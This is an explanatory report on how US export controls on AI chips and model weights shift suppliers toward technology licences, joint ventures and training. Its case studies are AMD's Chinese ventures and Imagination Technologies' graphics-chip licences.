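# How export controls on AI chips and models shift developers toward licensing and local partnerships

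## What is controlled, and the other ways to supply AI technology

An export control forbids sending listed items, software or technology to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses, without a government permit called an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, sets the US rules for civilian technology. Since October 2022 BIS has restricted who may buy the most powerful AI chips, and in June 2026 it extended controls to some AI models through a letter to their developer, Anthropic.

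A company barred from selling its product to a customer can still try to earn money from that customer by licensing its designs to a local firm, entering a joint venture, or sending engineers to teach. The customer can also find other routes, such as renting the same chips in a third country. Many such deals followed the controls, but some would have happened anyway, because companies licensed designs and formed joint ventures abroad long before any government restricted AI chips. Strictly, substitution means a switch to another channel that would not have happened, or not on that scale, without the control.

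A contract to supply AI technology may require the recipient to guard chips against theft and keep out forbidden customers (security conditions) without requiring it to test a model for dangerous capabilities, prevent its misuse or report incidents (safety practices).

### Chips, weights and remote access

An AI chip is a processor built to do a great many simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the work of training and running an AI model. Nvidia's A100 and H100 are well-known examples, and developers link thousands of them together in data centres. BIS identifies the chips it controls mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Under the October 2023 thresholds, a chip falls into the strictest class if it scores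 at least 4,800, or if it has a lower score but high performance for its area of silicon. The A100 scores just under 5,000 and the H100 nearly 16,000.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training. The law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes them as the parameters that help determine a model's output for a given input, and notes that producing them takes vast quantities of data and computing power. Once produced, they can be copied without that data or computing power. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards without further help from the developer. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open weights), while others keep them on their own or a partner's servers (closed weights) and let customers send questions and receive answers.

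Remote access means using chips or models over a network while they stay in another country. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion recorded in January 2025, RAND Corporation researcher Lennart Heim compared chips with missiles and noted that a user can dial in to a computer instead of keeping it in the basement. For years, remote access was a large gap in the controls. BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships no hardware, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and presents the remote access restrictions BIS issued in November 2026 as a significant departure from it.

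### What a buyer gets through each channel

| Channel | What the buyer gets | What stays with the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chip (direct export) | A working product, to install, share out or resell for as long as it lasts | The design, and the skill to make the next one |
| Rented computing | The use of chips for a period, to train or run the buyer's own models | The chips, and the power to cut off the service |
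| Model access | Answers from a finished model, and sometimes limited adjustment of it | The weights and the training methods |
| Technology licence | The right to use a design, patent, software or model, usually with the documents | Ownership, and contractual limits on territory, purpose and time |
| Joint venture | A share in a company that holds whatever the partners put into it | Whatever the partner held back, plus its votes in the venture |
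| Training of staff | Skills that engineers can carry over to later products | Nothing it can take back |

Real deals often combine these ways of supplying technology. A joint venture is only a form of ownership, and its legal treatment depends mainly on what the foreign partner contributes, whether chips, design files, staff or just money. A technology licence for a chip design gives the licensee no chips until a factory agrees to make them, and it may be worth little without engineers to explain the design choices.

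The channels also differ in how long the supplier has leverage over the buyer. A cloud company can end a rental in an afternoon, while a chip in the buyer's own building keeps working, although it ages and the buyer will want its successor. Know-how transfer (teaching the skills needed to use, change or reproduce a technology) gives the recipient skills that no later regulation can remove. For a government, a shift from selling chips to teaching design could therefore be worse than the sale it replaced, depending on how much the recipient learns, which varies widely between contracts.

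### Suppliers who may not sell and developers who may not buy

Two quite different decisions go under the name of substitution, and the evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

A supplier that loses the right to sell finished goods in a market still has its designs and manufacturing knowledge. Supplier substitution occurs when it turns to a technology licence, a joint venture or paid teaching to earn from that market instead. Showing that this happened requires identifying a sale that the control blocked, or would have blocked, and a reason to think the supplier would otherwise have preferred to sell.

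Developer substitution occurs when a developer that has lost the right to buy chips or models rents chips abroad, pays for access to another company's model, or finds a partner that is allowed to own the hardware. *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes how this worked until late 2026. US rules generally barred the export of advanced chips to China and to companies with a Chinese parent, but those companies could still rent capacity in data centres elsewhere, including in Southeast Asia. The chipmaker can then sell to a data centre in Malaysia instead of one in China, and its total exports may hardly fall. A control can therefore lead to a lot of renting without leading to any technology licensing.

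Buyers can also change supplier. When the United States planned limits on most of the world in 2025, Nvidia and its American rival AMD argued that some countries would turn to China for their AI technology, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Such a switch would be a drawback of the controls, but a country that bought Chinese chips instead of American ones would still be buying finished chips, so it would not be evidence of a move toward licensing or local partnerships.

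### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The first broad controls date from 7 October 2022. On 17 October 2023, BIS issued further rules that it said reinforced the earlier limits on China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture advanced chips of military importance. As Heim explained on ChinaTalk, the 2023 rules also required export licences for chips going to more countries, notably the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

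On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released a far more ambitious scheme, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The preamble set out two concerns. Advanced models could help non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction and could support offensive cyber operations; the same models, in the hands of vetted organisations working under secure conditions, could bring large economic and social benefits. BIS wanted to let chips spread while choosing where they went, and it sorted the world into three tiers, which a legal briefing on Mondaq summarises:

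- Tier 1 consisted of 18 close allies of the United States. Chips could go there without an individual export licence if neither the recipient nor its parent company had its headquarters outside the group.
- Tier 2 was most of the world. A shipment needed an export licence, an approved status for the data centre or one of several exceptions.
- Tier 3 held China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, to which shipments stayed essentially prohibited.

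BIS (2025) allowed a single recipient to receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million in a calendar year without an export licence, or about 1,700 H100s. For large data centres, the rule favoured companies headquartered in a Tier 1 country or the United States. They could seek one "universal" approval and then build in most of the world, while a company from a Tier 2 country had to apply for each location, under a ceiling on total computing power. Heim's example was Microsoft, which had needed an export licence for every shipment to the Emirates and under the rule could hope for one approval to cover them all. The rule's design therefore pushed toward local partnership, because a Tier 2 country that wanted a lot of computing power quickly would have had a reason to invite in an American cloud company rather than buy the chips itself.

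The rule also contained the first US control aimed at model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Heim estimated that the computing for training at that scale cost more than $100 million. An exporter would have needed permission to send such weights anywhere in the world, with an exception for companies based in the most trusted countries. According to WilmerHale, the rule exempted published weights and any closed model trained with fewer operations than the strongest published one, so the threshold would have risen whenever someone released a larger open model. It also exempted closed models built on top of published weights, as long as the extra training used no more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 10 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria when it issued the rule.

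Exporters were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025, but earlier that week Jeffrey Kessler, the new under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation. The European Commission welcomed the change; the rule had put some EU member states in Tier 2. The older controls stayed in force. According to Mondaq, they required export licences for China, most of the Middle East and companies anywhere with a Chinese parent.

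BIS has since loosened some controls and tightened others. In January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). It did not formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule until 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access. The rescission also ended the control on model weights, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

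Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule's tiers or its control on model weights, so a partnership signed in late 2025 cannot be a response to obligations under it. Between January and May 2025, however, companies had good reason to expect that they would have to comply, and a firm negotiating a deal then may have shaped it around the rule.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The new term has the same legal definition as AI, and the order leaves older regulations unchanged, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The "super intelligence (SI) chips" in BIS's notice of the November rule are the chips that earlier rules called advanced computing or AI chips.

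### When a technology licence escapes the control

US export controls cover software and technology as well as goods, which limits how far a company can avoid them by selling knowledge instead. BIS gives each controlled item a classification code with a letter for its type: A for equipment, D for software and E for technology. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090. Software for developing or producing them falls under 3D001, and the technology for doing so under 3E001. The short-lived control on model weights was 4E091, which classified them as technology, alongside blueprints and process recipes.

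Technology here means the information needed to develop, produce, use or repair an item, including design files, manuals and what an engineer explains aloud. It can be exported without leaving the country. If a company in California discloses controlled technology to a foreign national on its staff, US law generally treats the disclosure as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. BIS sometimes waives the licence requirement for deemed exports, as it did in the AI Diffusion Rule for permanent regular employees of companies from the most trusted countries. Separately, an American who provides "support" for certain military-intelligence or weapons purposes may need an export licence even if no listed item changes hands. BIS warned in May 2025 that this could include support for training AI models on behalf of Chinese companies.

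A technology licence for a listed chip design therefore needs permission much as the chip does. It escapes only in narrower circumstances.

One way to supply AI technology is to share what is not on the control list. Designs below the performance thresholds may fall outside it, as may separate building blocks of a chip, general engineering methods and anything already published. In WilmerHale's reading, the control on model weights did not necessarily cover a model's architecture and supporting code. A developer could conceivably have taught a partner how to build a model even though it could not hand over the finished one.

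Another exemption is for foreign origin. A design created in Britain or China without American technology may lie outside US jurisdiction. But BIS also claims authority over foreign-made items that contain more than a minimal share of US content, and over certain items that are the "direct product" of US technology, software or production equipment. Most makers of advanced chips depend on American design software or manufacturing tools at some stage. In May 2025 guidance described by Mondaq, BIS asserted a "high probability" that Chinese designers of advanced chips such as Huawei's Ascend series had needed an export licence to send their design files to the factory. A company may therefore be free to license a foreign design but unable to have the chip made.

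In the last case, the licensee received files and training before a control took effect, and a government cannot take back what it learned. New versions, further support and further exports may still need permission, so the arrangement can become outdated.

### Exporting, licensing and investing abroad

Economists studied the choice between these channels decades before AI chips existed. In the late 1970s, the British economist John Dunning proposed that it depends on three kinds of advantage. The firm must own something that foreign rivals lack, such as a patented design. It may also gain from producing in the foreign country instead of at home, and from keeping the asset inside the firm instead of letting others use it. In Dunning's scheme, a firm with the asset and a reason to keep it in-house exports if home is the better place to produce, and invests abroad if the foreign country is.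 If it has no strong reason to keep the asset in-house, it licenses the technology.

When a tariff makes exporting to a country expensive, firms respond by building factories there. An export control also impedes exporting, but building abroad is a poor way around it because US rules still apply to the technology in a foreign factory and often to the products made there. Investing abroad helps an American company only where the US government objects to local ownership of the chips but would accept American ownership.

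Ignatius Horstmann and James Markusen explained in 1987 why firms often refuse to license. A licensee can trade on the owner's reputation while lowering quality. To prevent this, the owner must leave the licensee enough profit to make maintaining quality worthwhile, and if that costs too much, the owner does better to invest and run the business itself. In 1996 they modelled a firm that knows little about demand in a new market. A contract with a local company lets the firm learn about demand before it invests in a subsidiary, so licensing can be a first stage of direct investment. The same reasoning applies to a market where the rules may change next year, because a firm would also want to avoid a large fixed investment there. The 1996 model also offers an explanation for many licences and partnerships that is unrelated to export controls, and this explanation has to be ruled out before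 concluding that firms adopted them as substitutes for controlled exports.

Teaching also costs money, as David Teece found in a 1977 study of 26 international technology transfers, mostly in chemicals, petroleum refining and machinery. The cost of passing on the know-how, as distinct from the equipment, averaged 19 per cent of total project costs and ranged from 2 to 59 per cent. It was lower when the supplier had transferred the same technology before. The sample included no chip designs or AI models, so the percentages do not apply to them, but the general finding that know-how costs money to transfer, and that the amount varies, probably does.

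### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip company can earn 100 from a direct sale to a foreign customer if the government permits it, and the company estimates the probability of permission at p. The expected value of pursuing the sale is 100p. The company could instead license its technology for a fee of 40. Teaching the customer's engineers would cost 8, and losing business to the new rival created by the licence would cost another 12, so the licence is worth 40 − 8 − 12 = 20.

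If the licence needs no permission, the company prefers it to the sale when the probability of approval, p, is below 0.2, because the sale's expected value, 100p, is then less than the licence's value of 20. With a 50% chance of approval, the sale has an expected value of 50 and the company pursues it, but with a 10% chance, the expected value falls to 10 and the company licenses instead.

Now suppose that the technology licence also needs permission, which the government grants with probability q, and that the company spends nothing on teaching until the government decides. The licence is then worth 20q, and the threshold for p falls to 0.2q. This means the company licenses only if the technology licence is more than five times as likely to be approved as the sale. If q is one half, for example, p must be below 0.1. If officials judge the design as they judge the chip, so that q equals p,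 licensing never beats selling, however strict the control.

The control itself can change the cost of 12, because part of that cost is sales that the licensee would take from the company in the licensee's country. A company with little hope of making those sales anyway loses little by licensing. If the cost drops to 4, the licence is worth 28 and the threshold for an unrestricted licence rises to 0.28. A strict control can therefore make a company less afraid of creating a competitor, at least until the competitor begins to export. The example also leaves out two things that real companies do. Some first apply for permission to sell and turn to licensing only after a refusal. Others redesign the product to fall just below the control threshold and keep selling it, which may earn more than any licence.

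Even so, the arithmetic leads to a testable prediction. Suppliers should switch from selling products to supplying know-how where the government controls the product but not the know-how, as with unlisted designs, technology of foreign origin, and skills taught before the rules changed. Where the same agency restricts both, technology licences should be rare, and buyers should adapt instead by renting chips and borrowing models. Frequent new licences for listed designs, granted to customers who could not have bought the chips, would count against this prediction.

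## AMD's technology licences to Chinese partners, 2015 to 2026

In early 2015 the world's fastest publicly known supercomputer was Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, China. It ran on about 80,000 Intel Xeon and Xeon Phi processors, according to Fox Business' *The U.S. Government Crushes Intel Corporation's Chinese Supercomputer Chip Sales*, and China planned an upgrade with newer Xeons that would have raised its speed from 33 petaflops to over 110. (A petaflop is roughly a quadrillion calculations per second.) The US government refused to let Intel supply the chips.

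In The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015), Intel said the Commerce Department had told it in August 2014 that it needed an export licence to ship Xeon parts for certain supercomputer projects of Inspur, a Chinese customer. Intel applied and the department refused. On 18 February 2015 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added four organisations to the Entity List, its list of restricted foreign organisations: the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which had built the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, and three national supercomputing centres. BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) explained that US officials believed the Tianhe machines served "nuclear explosive activities". Any item under US jurisdiction now needed an export licence to reach the four, and BIS would judge applications case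 by case.

These measures covered particular buyers and projects, not all Xeon sales to China, and other Chinese supercomputer builders kept buying American processors for years. The Register predicted that the refusal would still push Beijing to spend more on its own chip industry. A year later AMD, Intel's much smaller rival, licensed a processor design to a Chinese group, so the episode looks like a clear case of a blocked sale leading to a technology licence.

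### The licence and its two companies

AMD and Intel make processors that use the x86 instruction set, the basic commands that most personal computers and servers run. In February 2016 AMD agreed to license x86 technology to a Chinese investment company, Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment (THATIC), for $293 million plus royalties on the chips. Sugon, a state-backed supercomputer maker with military as well as civilian customers, owned a majority of THATIC.

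AMD and THATIC set up two companies with similar names and different owners. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List* gives the shareholdings.

| | HMC (Haiguang Microelectronics) | Hygon (Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design) |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's share | 51% | 30% |
| Chinese partner's share | 49% | 70% |
| Role | Holds the x86 licence and manages production | Designs the products and sells them |

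AMD licensed its technology to HMC, in which it held a majority stake, so the designs stayed inside a company it controlled. HMC managed the chips' manufacture, while Hygon adapted the design for Chinese customers and sold the chips under its own name. Because Hygon was under Chinese control, the partners could present the processor as a domestic product. Domestic processors are a goal of the Chinese government, which gives domestic companies preferential treatment.

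US export controls or foreign investment review could have stopped the deal. *How a Big U.S. Chip Maker Gave China the 'Keys to the Kingdom'* (O'Keeffe and Spegele, 2019), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that AMD removed the parts of the design that would have required an export licence, such as its encryption technology. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, but it had no clear authority over a joint venture abroad that gave no foreigner control of a US company.

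The ownership structure therefore mattered for CFIUS review and for the "domestic" label, but the need for an export licence depended on what AMD technology remained in the design.

### Did Washington object?

O'Keeffe and Spegele interviewed more than a dozen current and former officials, along with industry executives and lawyers. They report that shortly before AMD announced the deal, Defense Department officials learned that the partners had given a presentation in China about how the deal could make the country a leader in processors. The officials began looking for ways to unwind the deal and repeatedly pressed AMD to submit it to CFIUS. AMD declined, arguing that CFIUS had no jurisdiction, and the Treasury eventually agreed. In June 2017 the Commerce Department sent AMD an "is-informed letter" saying it suspected an export control violation. AMD replied that it was complying with the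 rules. Some officials thought AMD had designed the two-company structure to get around regulators. Robert Spalding, a retired general who had worked on the matter at the National Security Council, said the deal had given China "the keys to the kingdom".

AMD rejected this in a statement, which Tom's Hardware printed in full in *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement*. It said it had briefed the Defense and Commerce Departments and other agencies from 2015 onward, before entering the ventures, and had "received no objections whatsoever from any agency". According to AMD, the Commerce Department had told it before any transfer that the technology was not restricted. AMD also said the design performed worse than processors already on sale. The newspaper stood by its reporting, according to *AMD Denies Improperly Giving Sensitive Chip Technology to China* (Pressman,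 2019).

Much of both accounts can be true. The Commerce Department determined whether the technology was on the control list, and the Treasury determined whether CFIUS could review the venture. Both could give their answers even if the Pentagon disliked the deal. The accounts do conflict on whether anyone in government objected before the companies signed, and the published evidence does not resolve that. But the officials mostly described frustration at having no power to intervene, which is consistent with AMD's claim that it had legal clearance. Congress considered giving CFIUS wider authority over joint ventures abroad but, after heavy opposition from business, left the provision out of the law it passed in August 2018.

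### What the Chinese partners received

AMD licensed one generation of its technology, the Zen design behind its first Epyc server processors of 2017. Hygon's version, called Dhyana, was close to a copy. Burt (2018) reported in *Chinese Company Building x86 Chips Under Joint Venture With AMD* that programmers adapting Linux to Dhyana needed to change fewer than 200 lines of code. Hygon also added encryption circuits that met Chinese government requirements.

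How much the partners learned is harder to establish. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV* (2019) at first reported that AMD had shared the design's register transfer level (RTL) description, which engineers can read and rework much like source code. AMD then said it had not. The venture could modify some parts of the chip, and unnamed sources said other parts were closed to it. In CRN's *AMD Disputes WSJ Story Claiming Chinese Joint Ventures Sidestepped U.S. Regulations*, an AMD spokesperson said the company's protections left no practical way to reverse engineer the core or develop it into later generations.

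Chinese participants hoped for more. Sun Ninghui, head of the computing institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which works closely with Sugon, compared the approach to the one China took with high-speed trains, which was to bring in foreign technology, absorb it, and then innovate. TechNode's *Did AMD really give away keys to the kingdom* (2019) argued instead that a few companies had passed off imports as a domestic breakthrough and that the deal did little to reduce China's dependence on American chips.

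The partners brought a near-copy of Epyc to market, which is poor evidence that they could design its successor. However, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that most of the work took place on the venture's side, which would have given its engineers practice. The deal was clearly a technology licence, but AMD has declined to give the details that would show whether it also transferred a large amount of know-how.

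### The 2019 listing and what it could not undo

On 24 June 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Sugon, THATIC, Hygon and HMC on the Entity List, together with a computing institute owned by the Chinese military. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) named Sugon as one of three organisations leading China's effort to build an exascale supercomputer, a machine capable of a billion billion calculations per second, and noted that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses and users of its computers. BIS listed the other three companies because of their ownership links to Sugon. It would now presume that it should deny any export licence application, a stricter policy than the case-by-case review of 2015. AMD could therefore no longer send controlled technology to HMC, even though it owned 51 per cent of the company.

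AMD stopped giving the ventures technical assistance, but it had already decided against sharing newer designs. Nearly three weeks before the listing, Su told Tom's Hardware that the agreement was "a single-generation technology license" and that AMD was not discussing further transfers. She did not say whether the trade war between the two countries had influenced that decision. AMD had also collected most of its money. Tom's Hardware put AMD's licensing revenue from the venture at $88 million in 2016, $52 million in 2017, $86 million in 2018 and $60 million in the first three months of 2019, a total of $286 million. That is close to the entire fee if none of it was royalties.

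The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that an Entity List entry forbids new exports, re-exports and transfers within China of goods, software or technology under US jurisdiction. It does not require the recipient to return design files that it received lawfully, and the recipient's engineers keep the knowledge they gained. By the time of the listing, Dhyana chips were already in production, and some were running in supercomputers.

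A late control can still hurt the recipient by cutting off support and newer designs. Experts told O'Keeffe and Spegele that the listing would make later generations difficult and that even continued production of the current one was uncertain without AMD's help. How much a late control hurts therefore depends on what the recipient still lacks when it takes effect. BIS is aware of the timing problem, and in its 2015 notice it justified skipping public comment partly on the grounds that advance warning would encourage the targets to speed up their purchases. Skipping comment works against a buyer still waiting for a shipment, but it came too late for a licence whose main deliveries had happened years earlier.

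AMD may also have kept earning money from the licence after the listing. The wording of a later annual report suggests that it still expected royalties from the ventures' products.

Hygon survived and has continued to sell x86 server processors. It has also added a line of accelerators for AI and scientific computing, which it calls deep computing units. AMD and the press described the 2016 agreement as covering x86 processors and their supporting circuits. Without evidence that AMD also supplied accelerator technology, Hygon's AI accelerators should not be treated as a product of that licence. The licence plausibly contributed to them indirectly, since it helped to establish Hygon as a company with engineers, customers and revenue before it made AI chips.

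### The packaging plants

AMD made a second deal in the same period that may matter more for AI chips today. In April 2016 it sold 85 per cent of its two packaging plants, in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, to affiliates of the Chinese company Tongfu Microelectronics for about $371 million, and kept the rest. Packaging plants take silicon that another factory has made, test it, connect it to a base and enclose it. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026) traced the terms through Tongfu's filings with Chinese regulators. China's national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, supplied about three quarters of the purchase money.

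The ventures received the plants along with a licence to the packaging technology that AMD used in them. In its US filing, AMD described the licence as perpetual and irrevocable but did not include the agreement. Tongfu added in its filing that the licence is royalty-free, that the ventures cannot transfer it, and that it continues even if AMD sells its remaining shares. The ventures may use the technology only at the two plants, but they may use it for "AMD and other customers".

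In 2016 US officials saw packaging as routine work, and CFIUS did not review the sale. Packaging has since become one of the limits on AI chip production, because many AI chips combine several pieces of silicon and stacks of memory in one package. BIS responded in early 2025 with a list of approved packaging companies. Since 13 April 2025, shipments of advanced chips packaged by companies not on the list have needed an export licence. No packaging company from mainland China is on the list, and the Penang plant cannot qualify because its parent company is Chinese.

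The 2025 rule controls the movement of chips. AMD had transferred its packaging methods nine years earlier, and Wilcox finds no provision that restricts how Tongfu's plants use them for other customers. He also notes that US regulations leave open whether CFIUS could act on licences granted before the 2018 reform. The phrase "cannot reach" in his title needs some qualification, because a chip that goes through the Penang plant may still need an export licence under the 2025 rule, and BIS may claim authority over a foreign chip if American software or equipment was used to produce it. US rules can therefore limit which chips enter the plants, even though AMD's permission to use the methods has no end date.

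It is unclear whether AMD's technology has helped anyone the United States wanted to exclude. In a passage about the former AMD plants, Tongfu's 2016 filing names HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, as an important customer. Wilcox found no later public filing showing that Tongfu had used the licensed technology for customers other than AMD. Tongfu has declined to tell investors whether the Penang plant packages Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The licence covers only the methods the two plants used at the time of the sale, which Wilcox describes as a foundation for advanced packaging. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, not Tongfu, packages AMD's MI300X AI chip, using newer techniques.

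Washington could respond by putting Tongfu itself on the Entity List, but that would hurt AMD. AMD's *Form 10-Q* for mid-2019, a quarterly report to US regulators, records purchases of $304 million from the packaging ventures in six months. In the first nine months of 2025, purchases came to $1.5 billion, more than three times as much per month, and Wilcox believes that no other supplier could take on that volume for AMD's main processors. A licensor usually has some hold over its licensee through new versions and technical support, but AMD has come to depend on its licensee.

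### Did the Intel refusal cause the deals?

The episode is a weak example of supplier substitution, because the sale blocked in 2015 was Intel's, whereas AMD licensed its own design. AMD would also have needed an export licence to supply the Tianhe projects, but it could still sell processors to most Chinese customers. These included Sugon, which in 2019 was still building supercomputers with AMD, Intel and Nvidia parts.

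Intel, which had lost the supercomputer sales, also formed a partnership in China. It worked with Tsinghua University and Montage Technology to combine Xeon cores with a Chinese encryption chip, but it did not share the design of the cores, its most valuable technology. AMD, which needed money, licensed a version of its own core design.

AMD needed money. When Su took over in October 2014, the company had mounting debts and falling revenue, and some analysts expected it to seek bankruptcy protection. It lost $497 million in 2016, according to its annual report for 2018 (*10-K*). The Zen licence and the sale of the packaging plants were together worth $664 million before royalties. AMD also had less to lose than Intel from creating a Chinese competitor, because its share of the server market had shrunk since the mid-2000s.

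The Chinese government had wanted domestic chips for years. In 2011 the State Council called for tax benefits for chip packaging to help complete a national chip industry. Burt describes Chinese restrictions that pushed AMD, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and other American companies to form joint ventures if they wanted to stay in the market. IBM was already licensing its Power processor technology to Chinese partners when the Intel refusal became public.

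The timing makes it possible that the control influenced AMD's licensing. Three weeks after her appointment, Su met officials of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology in Beijing, where a vice minister urged AMD to form partnerships in the country. The meeting took place before the February 2015 listing but after the Commerce Department told Intel, in August 2014, that the Inspur projects needed an export licence. Chinese officials may already have known that supplies of Xeon chips were at risk, which would have made a licence for a comparable design more attractive. No published evidence shows that they raised the matter with AMD.

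The refusal's most likely effect was to increase Chinese demand for an x86 design under Chinese control, and perhaps the price that Beijing would pay for one. The customers it affected turned instead to China's own chips for the Tianhe line, whose development observers largely credit to the refusal, according to Tom's Hardware. There is firmer evidence that export controls shaped the content of AMD's licence, because AMD removed the encryption technology and says that it structured the ventures to comply with regulations. There is no sign that controls played any part in the packaging sale. AMD was giving up its last manufacturing plants to concentrate on design, and no rule prevented it from selling packaged chips to ordinary Chinese customers.

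### Terms on military use and safety

AMD's spokesperson told CRN that the Zen licence contracts limited sales of the processors to certain markets, which did not include the military. Burt adds that Hygon was to make chips only for China. AMD has not said who checked the buyers or what would have happened after a breach. AMD's choice of partner made the military restriction hard to rely on. As late as December 2016, Sugon described contributing to national defence as its "fundamental mission" on its website, and it told state media that the x86 technology could help China build an exascale supercomputer. When BIS listed Sugon in 2019, it cited military uses of the company's computers but did not say that any of those computers contained Hygon chips, so the notice does not prove that the partners broke the contract.

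The reported terms of the packaging licence restrict where Tongfu's ventures may use the technology but not whom they may serve. Neither AMD's statements nor the terms that Wilcox quotes mention safety practices, which is unsurprising because the 2016 agreements covered processors and packaging, and the companies were not supplying AI models. AMD did negotiate protections against reverse engineering, but these protected its own designs, not the people the finished chips might affect.

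## Imagination's graphics-chip licences and training for Chinese designers

The dispute over Imagination Technologies, a British company that designs graphics processors, is mainly about what it taught Chinese chip designers. Former insiders claim that from about 2020 it taught them how its own engineers develop a graphics processor, which customers do not normally learn. Imagination acknowledges the licences and says training is a normal part of them, but denies giving away its expertise.

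The first graphics processors (GPUs) only drew images on screens, but later ones were programmable, and developers began to run AI on them. Imagination licenses GPU designs and does not make chips itself. Companies such as Apple build the designs into their own chips for phones and other devices.

### A British company with Chinese state money

In 2017 Imagination had just lost Apple, its most important customer, and its share price had collapsed. Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm then based in California, bought it for £550 million, according to the BBC's *China's investment spree in UK gave it access to military-grade technology*. Two months earlier the United States had blocked Canyon Bridge from buying an American chip company, Lattice Semiconductor. At the time, the British government had weaker powers to stop such a sale.

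The money to buy Imagination came from China. A correction attached to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *The FCO's role in blocking foreign asset stripping in the UK* (2020), a transcript of evidence to MPs, describes the ownership. Canyon Bridge managed the fund that bought Imagination but held only 1 per cent of it. Yitai Capital, a Hong Kong company that Imagination's takeover documents called a "Chinese state-owned enterprise", held the other 99 per cent. China Reform, a state investment company, was the largest investor behind Yitai, with about 35 per cent.

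Ray Bingham, a Canyon Bridge partner who was running Imagination by then, told the MPs that the Chinese investors had no say in how the company was governed. But Ron Black, the chief executive until April 2020, says China Reform invited him to a meeting in Beijing in 2019 and asked him to work for it directly. In evidence to another committee of MPs, transcribed in Beyond the Vote's *China and the UK economy* (2026), he said his job would have been to move knowledge "from the brains of the British engineers to the Chinese engineers" and then lay off the British ones. He refused. The BBC asked China Reform about the allegation and received no comment.

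In early 2020 China Reform pressed for four new directors on Imagination's board. Black and other senior managers resigned, the British government raised objections, and China Reform gave up the plan. Black withdrew his resignation, but on 10 April the board dismissed him.

He took the company to an employment tribunal, which ruled in his favour in December 2024. In *Tech Biz Unfairly Fired CEO For Whistleblowing On China Deal*, Lennox (2024) describes his disclosures as warnings about the risks of moving the headquarters to China in return for investment. According to the Employment Tribunals' *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited and Others Reasons* (2026), these disclosures were the main reason for his dismissal. The tribunal also held him 20 per cent responsible, partly because he had coordinated the managers' resignations. It concluded that Bingham, who had been willing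 to keep him, joined the other directors to preserve board unity and because of pressure from China Reform.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Bingham's description of investors who only offered advice, and it makes Black's account of their ambitions more believable. But the case was about a dismissal in April 2020, and the 2026 reasons contain no ruling on the Chinese licences that followed.

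### Finished blocks and architectural licences

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU designers received key technologies from British company Imagination Technology* describes two main kinds of licence that Imagination sells. Under the more common kind, the customer gets a complete graphics processor design to place inside its own chip, along with documents and technical support. The customer has to know how to connect the design to the rest of the chip, but not why Imagination's engineers arranged the inside as they did.

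An architectural licence lets the customer design its own graphics processor based on Imagination's technology. The customer can develop its own calculating units, memory caches and the connections between them, but has to balance these parts against each other. This takes far more knowledge than installing a finished block, so a supplier can hardly sell such a licence without giving the customer some training.

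The Chinese companies Moore Threads, Biren Technology and Innosilicon reportedly bought architectural licences. Innosilicon has publicly acknowledged using Imagination's technology in its graphics processors. Moore Threads and Biren say their processors use their own architectures, but a company could have learned from Imagination and still developed its own architecture.

The most detailed description of the deals comes from one unnamed former employee, who spoke to UK-China Transparency, a research group. As Tom's Hardware summarises it, the deals had three parts:

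- The Chinese companies received the designs, documents and support that come with an ordinary licence.
- Imagination's senior hardware and software architects taught the customers directly. The source said this had happened only once before, with Apple.
- Imagination wrote new documents for these customers, covering its internal specifications, its design process and how it checks a design for errors.

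The third part, an account of the design process, might be the most valuable to a new chip designer. It would help the customer make design decisions for a different chip, whereas a finished design shows only what Imagination's engineers decided.

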